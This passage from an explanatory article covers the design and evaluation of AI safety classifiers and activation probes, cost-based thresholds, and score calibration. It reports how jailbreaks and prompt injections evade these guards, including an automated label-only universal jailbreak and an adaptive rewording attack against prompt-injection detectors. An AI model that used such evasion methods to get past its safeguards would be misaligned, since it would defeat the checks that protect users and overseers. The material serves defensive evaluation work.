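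The probe's scores correlated less with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's did. This is probably because both classifiers process the text from outside the protected model, while the probe reads that model's internal processing of it. Wording that causes a separate classifier to misclassify a request may not hide the request from the probe, because the protected model has to interpret the request to answer it.

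Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. That may be true of many attacks, but the middle-layer probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested failed completely against an adaptive search. The 7,000 exchanges in Anthropic's comparison were static attacks, so they don't show how well the company's probe would resist an attacker who targeted it directly.

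Long inputs can also defeat a probe. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe averaging its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the surrounding text diluted the signal. Using the highest value of a moving average instead reduced the misses to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. A more elaborate probe missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues shortened the exchanges in their comparison to at most 20,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about very long prompts.

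The Google research supports combining the two kinds of detector. When the more elaborate probe deferred about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large. Kramár and colleagues also report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### The final system

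In Anthropic's final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are on a log-odds scale, so adding them in full would treat them as independent evidence. A weighted average doesn't assume independence. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, which still indicates harm. An attacker who fools the classifier therefore also has to overcome the probe's score. But if the attacker keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold, the classifier never runs.

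Anthropic ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. If the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute is 5.5% × 3, or 0.165 units. That is about one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 1.3 units, which agrees with the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. According to Anthropic, the system would add about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

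The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the earlier design. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one. These rates also count every refusal, so they don't show how many of the refused requests were harmless.

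### How much the attack tests prove

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. One vulnerability is too few to show that the final system is more robust than the cascade before it. If the two were equally vulnerable, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. At the rate for separate classifiers, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person may make thousands of similar ones, so the real uncertainty is greater.

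The case for judging whole exchanges is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for separate classifiers. However, the separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while two of the whole-exchange systems protected Claude Opus 4 and the third protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for the third system, whose probe reads the activations of the model it protects.

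The test also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The samples and higher reward should have made attacks easier to find, which counts in favour of the later systems, but the new questions may have been harder or easier than the old ones.

Anthropic designed the systems, ran the tests and set the criteria for success. Its bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In a later independent test, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*) used an automated attack that relies only on the classifiers' output labels. It produced a universal jailbreak of the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November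 2025, just before the final system's trial. The attack took 660,000 queries and triggered so many flags that the researchers recommend monitoring patterns across interactions.

### Later versions

Anthropic kept the two-stage design for newer risks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, use an activation probe followed by a classifier. When the safeguards flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A false positive gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so the operator can set a lower threshold. Anthropic deliberately set the safeguards to flag many requests that were probably harmless.

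Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way around them within days of the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. By September, Anthropic had reduced false positives for the next version, Fable 5.1, to below the level at Fable 5's launch, and it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

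## Turning scores into probabilities and thresholds

An operator has to know what the scores mean to decide how low to set a threshold. A raw score of 0.9 marks an attachment as more suspicious than 0.8 does, but the attachment may not have a 90% chance of being malicious.

### Calibration and ranking

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For every value *p*:

P(malicious | score = *p*) = *p*

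A detector ranks well if malicious inputs usually score higher than benign ones, and it can do this without being calibrated. Halving every score of a calibrated detector would ruin its calibration but leave the order unchanged. Conversely, a detector that gave every attachment a score of 0.01%, the mail scanner's base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling malicious attachments from benign ones.

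Ranking is enough when a later step checks the results. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes a system that searches software for memory-safety flaws. It uses a model's scores only to decide which code to examine first, and confirms findings by analysing the surrounding code and reproducing the flaw.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven text datasets, each about half harmful. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed the most harmful content, 54%. Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate of the five, had a higher calibration error but missed 7.5%.

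### Three ways to recalibrate a score

All three common methods leave the detector unchanged and fit a separate function, a calibrator, that converts its raw scores into probabilities. The builder fits the calibrator to labelled examples that the detector did not train on. Otherwise, as scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains, the detector's unusually good results on its training data would push the probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

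**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve. The builder runs the detector on the calibration examples, records each raw score *z*, and converts it to a probability *q*:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*az* + *b*))

The software then chooses the *a* and *b* that make the true labels most likely. Changing *a* stretches or compresses the scores, and changing *b* shifts them all up or down. Platt's method replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets to avoid overconfidence. With 100 malicious examples, the target for each is 101/102, or about 0.99.

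**Temperature scaling** keeps only the stretching. It divides *z* by a single number *T*, the temperature, before applying the same curve with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A score of *z* = 4 normally gives a probability of 98%, but with *T* = 2 it gives 88%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found this surprisingly effective. On one set of photographs, it reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. All six general-purpose models in Hu's test were overconfident, and fitting one temperature to each cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict. But with two classes, no temperature can move a probability across 50%, so the method can't correct a detector's scores if they are too high because it was trained on too many attacks.

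**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability never falls as the raw score rises. It sorts the calibration examples by score and treats each as a block with a value of 1 if malicious and 0 if benign. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next, it merges the two and assigns the merged block the average of its labels, repeating until the values never fall. Suppose six examples in order of rising score have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The 1 in second place merges with the two 0s after it, giving 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. Any input that scores at least as high as the fifth example then gets a probability of 100%, based on only two examples.

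This tendency to overfit makes the amount of data important. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on eight problems. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration examples, and isotonic regression did at least as well with 1,000 or more. However, at least 3% of the examples in each problem were positive. A thousand random attachments from the mail scanner would probably contain no malware, so its builder has to count the malicious examples as well as the total. Very unequal classes can also make an S-shaped curve fit badly, according to scikit-learn.

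The type of model partly indicates how its probabilities need correcting. Naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 because it counts related words as separate evidence, while boosted decision trees push them towards the middle. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found neural networks well calibrated in 2005, but the larger ones that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident. A builder therefore has to measure the calibration of each new model.

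### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts inputs into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its inputs that are malicious. The table does this for the mail scanner's 1,090 daily alarms, using invented scores.

| Score | Alarms | Average score | Malicious files predicted | Malicious files found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
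| 0 to 0.2 | 900 | 0.05 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.96 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 1,090 | | 151 | 90 | 61 |

With *n* inputs in total and *n*ₘ in bin *m*:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |share malicious in bin *m* − average score in bin *m*|

This is the same as adding up the differences in the last column and dividing by the number of alarms. The result is 61 / 1,090, or 5.6%. The scanner is overconfident in every bin.

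When attacks are rare, averaging calibration error over all inputs can hide large errors among the alarms. If the scores of the other 998,910 attachments were accurate, the ECE for the whole day's mail would be 61 / 1,000,000, or about 0.006%. The scanner would look almost perfectly calibrated even though it predicted 151 malicious files among its alarms and there were only 90. The builder should therefore measure calibration over the range of scores where the company makes decisions.

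The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, so it needs no bins. A prediction of 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01 if the file is malicious and 0.81 if it is benign. If every alarm in the table had its bin's average score, the Brier score would be 0.051. Replacing each average with the true share of malicious files in that bin would lower it to 0.044.

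A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because the score also improves when a detector better separates malicious files from benign ones. A detector that gave all 1,090 alarms a probability of 8.3%, the share that were malicious, would have an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.076, worse than the overconfident scanner's. Reporting both measures reveals this difference. Neither shows how many errors the detector makes with high confidence, so *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts those separately for guard models.

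### Setting a threshold from costs

Once a score is a probability, the operator can calculate a threshold from the cost of each kind of error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the rule that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost. Let *C*_FP be the cost of blocking a benign attachment and *C*_FN the cost of delivering a malicious one. If an attachment has a probability *p* of being malicious, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, and delivering it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN. Blocking is cheaper when:

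(1 − *p*) × *C*_FP < *p* × *C*_FN

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If a blocked invoice costs the company 1 unit and a delivered piece of malware costs 500, the threshold for blocking is a malware probability of 1/501, or about 0.2%. So the company should block even an attachment that is 99% likely to be harmless.

These costs also make the first of the scanner's two original settings the better choice. It produces 1,000 false alarms and 10 misses a day, at a cost of 1,000 + 10 × 500 = 6,000 units. The stricter setting produces 100 false alarms and 20 misses, at a cost of 10,100 units. The stricter setting has much better precision, but it releases 910 attachments that the first setting flags, and 10 of these (1.1%) are malicious, well above the 0.2% threshold.

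The formula assumes that correct decisions have zero cost and that the operator measures all costs from the same starting point. Elkan found a violation in a widely used set of German loan data. Its published costs were 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the cost of refusing should be the same in both cases. Elkan recommends measuring gains and losses from the position before the decision, which makes such mistakes easier to avoid.

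Costs can also differ from one input to the next, so a single threshold may not suit them all. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2%.

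### Correcting for a different base rate

A cost-based threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate for the traffic the detector receives. Builders often train on equal numbers of malicious and benign examples, partly because some learning methods neglect a rare class. Elkan notes that standard pruning can simplify a decision tree to a single node that assigns everything to the common class. A model trained on equal classes estimates probabilities as if half of all attachments were malicious.

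The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how to correct them. Let *b* be the base rate in training, *b*′ the base rate in use, *p* the model's probability and *p*′ the corrected one. The model's odds are the odds of its training base rate multiplied by the likelihood ratio *L* of the evidence in the file:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *L* × *b* / (1 − *b*)

If malicious files and benign files each look the same as before, *L* has not changed, and the correct odds are:

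*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = *L* × *b*′ / (1 − *b*′)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes *L*:

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

If a model trained on equal classes gives a file a score of 0.99, the model's odds are 99 to 1 and the training odds are 1 to 1. The mail scanner's real odds are 1 to 9,999, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. This is above the 0.2% threshold, so the company should still block the file. The threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 0.95.

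An operator who doesn't know the new base rate can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, using the method Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The method corrects every score using a guess at the base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses stop changing. They trained a neural network on artificial data with equally sized classes, then applied it to data with a true base rate of 10%. The method estimated 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true rate. It would be much less useful for the mail scanner, where an error of 0.05 percentage points would be five times the true base rate. Labelling a random sample is not much easier, since 10,000 attachments contain one malicious file on average.

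Rebalancing the training data can also cause damage that the formula doesn't repair. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested several kinds of rebalancing on five data sets. Discarding examples of the common class until the classes were equal in size raised the average ECE from 5.2% to 18.6%. It also improved the average F1 slightly, so a builder who looked only at F1 would have seen a benefit. On the most unequal data set, with 70 common examples for each rare one, ECE rose from 0.8% to 39.5%. Liu attributes most of that rise to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples. But the comparison model behind this explanation was also trained on balanced data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of balance.

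Liu also tested SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones. This changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is, so *L* changes and the base-rate formula no longer applies. Platt scaling on separate data still worked, reducing the average ECE after SMOTE from 6.1% to 2.1%. Elkan's simpler advice is to train on the data as they are, then apply the cost-based threshold to the resulting probabilities.

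### Calibrating to the false-positive rate

When a security company retrains its detector every month, each new model distributes its scores differently, so a customer's rule to block everything above 0.8 may block far more or far less than before. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, Cisco, July 2026) proposes keeping the false-positive rate at each score constant from one model to the next, instead of trying to report the probability of an attack.

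The case for setting a threshold by its false-positive rate is that defenders can measure that rate on benign inputs, which are plentiful and change fairly slowly. Attacks are few, hard to label and quick to change. If a criminal campaign tripled the number of malicious attachments for a week, the precision of the mail scanner's alarms would rise from 8% to about 21%, and its old probabilities would be wrong. Its false-positive rate would stay the same because it is calculated only from benign files.

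The method has four steps:

1. Run the new model on a large collection of benign inputs and sort their scores.
2. For each score, find the share of benign inputs that score at least as high. This is the false-positive rate the detector would have with its threshold there.
3. Fit a rising curve that converts raw scores to a fixed scale, on which each value always stands for the same false-positive rate.
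4. Install the curve with the model, and fit a new one after every retraining.

The table gives the main points on Berlin's scale and what each would mean for the mail scanner.

| Threshold on the fixed scale | Share of benign inputs flagged | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | about 100,000 |
| 0.30 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 0.85 | 0.001% | about 10 |

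People could easily misread a score of 0.5 on this scale as a 50% chance of malware. At the scanner's first setting, only 8% of attachments that score 0.5 or more are malicious. A company that uses both kinds of score should give them different names.

#### How many benign examples are enough

The false-positive rate at a threshold is a proportion, so ordinary sampling theory shows how precisely a builder can measure it. For a small rate *p* measured on *n* benign examples, about 95% of measurements fall within 2√(*p*/*n*) of the true value. If the builder wants the error to be at most a fraction *r* of the rate itself, then 2√(*p*/*n*) = *rp*, which gives:

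*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*²*p*)

The builder needs 4 / (0.25² × 0.001) = 64,000 benign examples to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value. The true rate is then likely between 0.075% and 0.125%, or 750 to 1,250 false alarms a day for the mail scanner. A rate of 0.01% needs 640,000 examples for the same relative precision.

The error in a detector's false-positive rate depends on *n* × *p*, the number of false positives the builder can expect in the calibration data. With 64 expected false positives, the error is about a quarter of the target rate. *FARE* (2026), a method for catching services that secretly swap one image generator for another, gives an exact range for ten. With 10,000 examples and a target of 0.1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.048% to 0.171%. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, sets a threshold only if the expected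 number of false positives in the calibration data is at least 25. Its 80,000 human-written documents therefore support targets down to about 0.03%.

Measured false-positive rates vary about as much as the theory predicts. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) set thresholds for detecting watermarks in AI output, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. Over 20 random splits of the data into parts of 200 and 800, the measured rate ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%.

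A single day's mail would contain enough examples to set the scanner's threshold for a target of 0.01%, but only if someone removed the malware first. At that target, about 100 benign files should score above the threshold. If the builder treated the whole day's mail as benign, dozens of the 100 highest-scoring files would be malicious, and the threshold would be too high. The builder mainly needs to check the highest-scoring files, which number a few hundred a day.

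#### The credit-card test

Berlin tested the method on 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Berlin trained a logistic regression model on 30% of the data, fitted the curve to 59,706 legitimate payments from the rest, and measured the false-positive rate on another 139,315.

| Target false-positive rate | Raw score at that target | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0008 | 10.053% |
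| 1% | 0.0036 | 1.023% |
| 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

An operator would want a different scale from the raw scores because similar changes in the false-positive rate can require very different changes in the raw threshold. Reducing the rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the threshold by less than 0.02, while reducing it again to 0.01% moves the threshold almost to 1. The measured rates are close to their targets, but the 0.01% rate is based on only 13 wrongly flagged payments, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.005% and 0.016%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the model caught 83% of the fraud. That figure reflects the model rather than the calibration, because a detector that caught no fraud could match its false-positive targets equally well.

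The experiment used one model and one random split, and Berlin did not retrain the model, so it doesn't directly test the claim that thresholds keep their meaning from one version to the next. That claim is plausible because each version gets its own curve. The assumption that future benign traffic will resemble the calibration data is weaker, and the experiment can't test it because a random split of old data makes the calibration and test sets similar by design. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, uses a harder test, choosing thresholds on legitimate mail from one source and measuring the false-positive rate on mail from another.

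Berlin also chose a model that suits the method. Boosted decision trees are common in fraud detection, but on this data their scores bunched together at the top of the range, so they couldn't separate the most suspicious 0.1% of legitimate payments from one another. Calibration can't fix this, because no threshold can separate inputs that have the same score.

### Which decisions need a probability

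An operator needs a probability to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed attack. The bank in Elkan's example can't decide whether to approve a $5,000 payment from a false-positive rate alone, because the rate doesn't measure how likely that payment is to be fraudulent. The operator also needs a probability to combine a score with other evidence, such as whether a sender is new, and to compare alerts from detectors that look for different threats.

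A stable false-positive rate is enough when the limit is on how many benign inputs the system may flag. Examples include a promise to customers that the scanner will hold no more than one legitimate attachment in 1,000, a review team of fixed size, and blocking rules that must keep working after a monthly update. The false-positive rate is the safer choice for these uses because a builder can check it every day without finding any attacks. A company can keep both the false-positive rate and the probability for each input, because both come from the same raw score.

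### One score, several responses

A detector can use a different score threshold for each response. Berlin suggests blocking at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raising an alert at 1% and escalating at 10%. The mail scanner needs stricter limits because it handles so much traffic. The table gives one possible arrangement, assuming the scanner detects 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Score on the fixed scale | Response | Benign files a day | Malicious files a day |
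|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | Block | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Hold for an analyst | 900 | 10 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Deliver and log | 9,000 | 5 |
| Below 0.3 | Deliver | 989,900 | 5 |

Logging a file doesn't interrupt anyone, so the threshold for logging can be low. If an analyst later identifies a malicious file, they can use the log to find who else received something similar. Senders and recipients should see only the response, not the score.

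Human review is the most limited of these responses. At five minutes each, reviewing the 910 attachments held each day would take about 76 hours, or the full working time of nine or ten analysts. A company with two analysts can review about 190 a day. To hold only that many, it would have to raise the lower limit for review from 0.5 to about 0.61.

The company then has to decide what to do with the other 720 attachments. Suppose they contain four of the ten malicious files. Delivering them all would cost 4 × 500 = 2,000 units and blocking them all would cost about 716, so the company should block them and let recipients ask for a file's release. Limited review capacity doesn't change the probability at which blocking is worthwhile, but the calculation would be different if requests for release also went to the two analysts.

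The company also has to choose which files the analysts review. A common rule sends them the files with probabilities nearest 50%, where the detector is least confident. Hu found that reviewing the least confident half of the items lowered the error rate on the rest for every model tested. But about half the items in those test collections were harmful, and the error rate counted misses and false alarms equally. Under this rule, an attachment with a 2% chance of being malicious counts as a 98% confident "benign", so the mail scanner would probably deliver it without review, although its risk is ten times the threshold for blocking. When a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the closest decisions are those near 0.2%, so review is most useful there.

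## How calibration fails when attacks change

A calibrated score describes the whole group of inputs that receive it. Suppose the mail scanner gives 10,000 attachments a day a score of 0.1%, and 10 of them are malicious. The score is accurate, and the company delivers them all because 0.1% is below the 0.2% at which blocking becomes worthwhile. Now suppose the attackers behind the other 90 malicious attachments find a disguise that gives their files the same score. The group then contains 100 malicious attachments among 10,090, or about 1%. The company should now block the whole group, but every file in it still scores 0.1%, so the scanner delivers them.

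The base-rate formula can't correct this error because it assumes that only the number of malicious files has changed, not what they look like. Here the number is the same, but the share of malicious files that get this score has risen from 10% to 100%. That share is one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio, and the attacker controls it. Ordinary drift can change it too, but in no particular direction. An attacker searches for malicious files that score as safe, so files of this kind can become common in the mail even if they were rare in the calibration data.

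### Three detectors with fixed thresholds

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how the scores of three prompt-injection detectors change when the attacks change. In prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in text that a language model will process, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its task. Two of the detectors are versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The third is ProtectAI-v2, from another vendor.

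Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in a standard collection, then left it unchanged for five tests. The first test used the attacks from the same collection, which are stand-alone prompts. Two used instructions hidden in documents. Some of these instructions inserted scams or misinformation, while others changed the answer's form, for example by translating or encoding it. The fourth test used jailbreaks, and the last used harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

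| Test | Inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone attacks missed | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Hidden scams and misinformation missed | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Hidden hijacking instructions missed | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 339 | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

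The three detectors' miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. All three missed more than half of the attacks even in the collection used to set their thresholds, so some of the misses were not caused by a change in attacks. False-positive rates also changed. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of ordinary documents with no hidden instruction, instead of the intended 1%. The thresholds were already imprecise because each was based on only about four false positives, which is 1% of the collection's 399 benign prompts.

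### Severity and attack-only error

Biswas was mainly interested in the scores of the missed attacks. If *p* is the score and *t* the threshold, the severity of a detector's misses is:

*S* = average of (1 − *p*) over all attacks with *p* < *t*

A severity of 1 means that every missed attack scored 0. In every test with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.990 and 0.999, whether the detector missed 8% of the attacks or 97%. The smaller version of Prompt Guard missed many more attacks than the larger one, but its misses were almost equally severe.

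The low thresholds explain much of this uniformity. A missed attack has to score below *t*, so severity is always above 1 − *t*. The larger Prompt Guard had a threshold of 0.004, which forces its severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and checked that the missed attacks were not borderline. Their average scores were between two and thirty times lower than the thresholds. Severity would be more informative for a detector with a threshold near 0.5. It makes no difference to a system that acts on the verdict alone, but a very low score does extra damage in a system that adds up several detectors' scores or sends doubtful inputs to a reviewer.

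The second measure, attack-only calibration error, is the expected calibration error calculated on attacks alone. Every input is then malicious, so the correct score is always 1 and the error is the average of 1 − *p* over all attacks, caught or missed. On the hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a pooled error of 0.062 across the 60 attacks and 778 ordinary documents. Its attack-only error was 0.907, so the attacks' average score was only 0.093.

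The detector caught 47 of those 60 attacks despite its attack-only error of 0.907, because even a score of 0.01 was above its threshold. A high attack-only error doesn't prove poor calibration either. The scanner that gives every attachment the base rate is useless but perfectly calibrated, and its attack-only error is 0.9999. A high error means that a detector gives attacks low scores, which may be because its probabilities are wrong or because it can't tell attacks from benign inputs. A builder therefore also needs the miss rate and a measure of ranking.

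### Why the pooled error hides missed attacks

The gap between 0.062 and 0.907 follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a detector misses *m* attacks among *N* inputs.

1. In each bin of scores, the pooled error compares the number of malicious inputs with the number predicted, which is the sum of the scores. It adds up these differences and divides by *N*.
2. Imagine that the *m* missed attacks were benign. In a bin that holds *k* of them, the number of malicious inputs falls by *k* and the prediction stays the same, so the difference changes by at most *k*.
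3. Each missed attack is in exactly one bin, so the changes in all the bins add up to at most *m*.
4. After division by *N*, the missed attacks account for at most *m*/*N* of the pooled error.

If the mail scanner missed all 100 of its malicious attachments, they would add at most 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, to its pooled error. Adding more benign mail would shrink this figure further without making the misses any less serious. In Biswas's test, the 60 attacks could add at most 60/838, or 0.072, so a pooled error of 0.062 was close to the most they could have caused.

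The Brier score has the same weakness, because one missed attack adds at most 1/*N* to it. Measuring calibration only among the alarms exposed the scanner's overconfidence earlier, but it doesn't help here because missed attacks raise no alarms. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, 2026) similarly shows that expected calibration error can stay small however large the risk from overconfidence is, and that standard recalibration can leave this risk in place.

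### What lowered the scores

To find out why the detectors missed hidden instructions, Biswas separately varied whether the instruction was worded harmfully and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The table gives the average scores.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
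| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful-looking surface content, not to the presence of an instruction where none belongs. That fits the larger Prompt Guard, whose scores depended mostly on wording. It fits ProtectAI-v2 less well, because that detector gave its highest score to a harmlessly worded instruction with no document around it. Placing the instruction in a document lowered the score, and a further test showed that the document's length was not the reason. The instruction scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary text and 0.600 when surrounded by meaningless padding of the same length.

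About two in five of the hidden instructions worked as attacks on two small open language models, and the ones the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

Biswas also tried a simple adaptive attack, in which a language model reworded 91 hidden instructions as ordinary prose and the attacker kept whichever version scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, and ProtectAI-v2's from 65% to 87%. But the rewording also weakened the instructions. Only 15.4% of the attacks on Prompt Guard and 16.5% of those on ProtectAI-v2 both passed the detector and worked on the target model. Without rewording, the figures for the full set of 210 hidden instructions were 23% and 29% on the same target model. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that rewording every attack left the attacker worse off on average. An attacker who tested both the original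 and reworded versions and used the better one would avoid this loss.

These percentages are weak evidence about larger guard models. The study has a single author and tests three small detectors, and all its hidden instructions come from one collection and appear at the end of the document. Half the inputs in a length check had 19 tokens or fewer, which is much shorter than a typical email. The severity figure for the larger Prompt Guard on scams and misinformation is based on 13 missed attacks. The dilution argument holds for every detector, so these limitations don't affect it.

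### Calibration in other guard models

Larger guard models have similar problems. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on twelve datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. WildGuard was the best calibrated on prompts, with an average pooled calibration error of 14.4%. On one set of jailbreaks, it classified prompts very well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which language model wrote the text. Llama Guard's error was 10.5% on jailbroken replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar.

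Newer designs have lower reported errors. *Safety Reconstructed* describes a guard model that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the text. Its average error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the protected model's probabilities for possible next words, and had an error of 2.5% on one collection. The 8.75% and 2.5% figures combine harmful and harmless inputs, so they don't show how the models score the attacks they miss.

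### Reporting errors on attacks separately

The simplest remedy is to report the miss rate for each kind of attack, along with the scores of the missed attacks and the number tested. This keeps a high miss rate on one kind of attack from being averaged away by lower rates on others, and it doesn't require changing the detector. With these figures, the builder of the smaller Prompt Guard would have seen that it missed 8% of jailbreaks but 97% of hijacking attacks.

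However, the report covers only attacks that somebody has collected. Biswas's rewording raised one miss rate 40 percentage points above the rate for static attacks, so a builder who expects attackers to adapt has to include attacks optimised against the detector. Even then, the results cover only those attacks, and the next one could evade the detector more often.

### Abstaining on doubtful inputs

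A detector abstains when it gives no verdict and hands the input to a person or a stronger detector. Abstaining when confidence is low would help little with the attacks that the detectors missed in Biswas's tests, because the detectors gave those attacks scores close to zero, which indicate high confidence that an input is benign.

Another model can instead predict whether a guard model's verdict is right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained such models and tested them on collections left out of training. The predicted probabilities were wrong by at least 20 percentage points on average, but they were more useful for ranking verdicts. Accepting only the verdicts that the best model for each guard ranked as most trustworthy kept 24% to 36% of verdicts, with an error rate of no more than 10%. The rest would need another check, which is a lot of traffic for a large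 service. Faulkner and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to fool both models. Since both examine the same text, one disguise might work on both.

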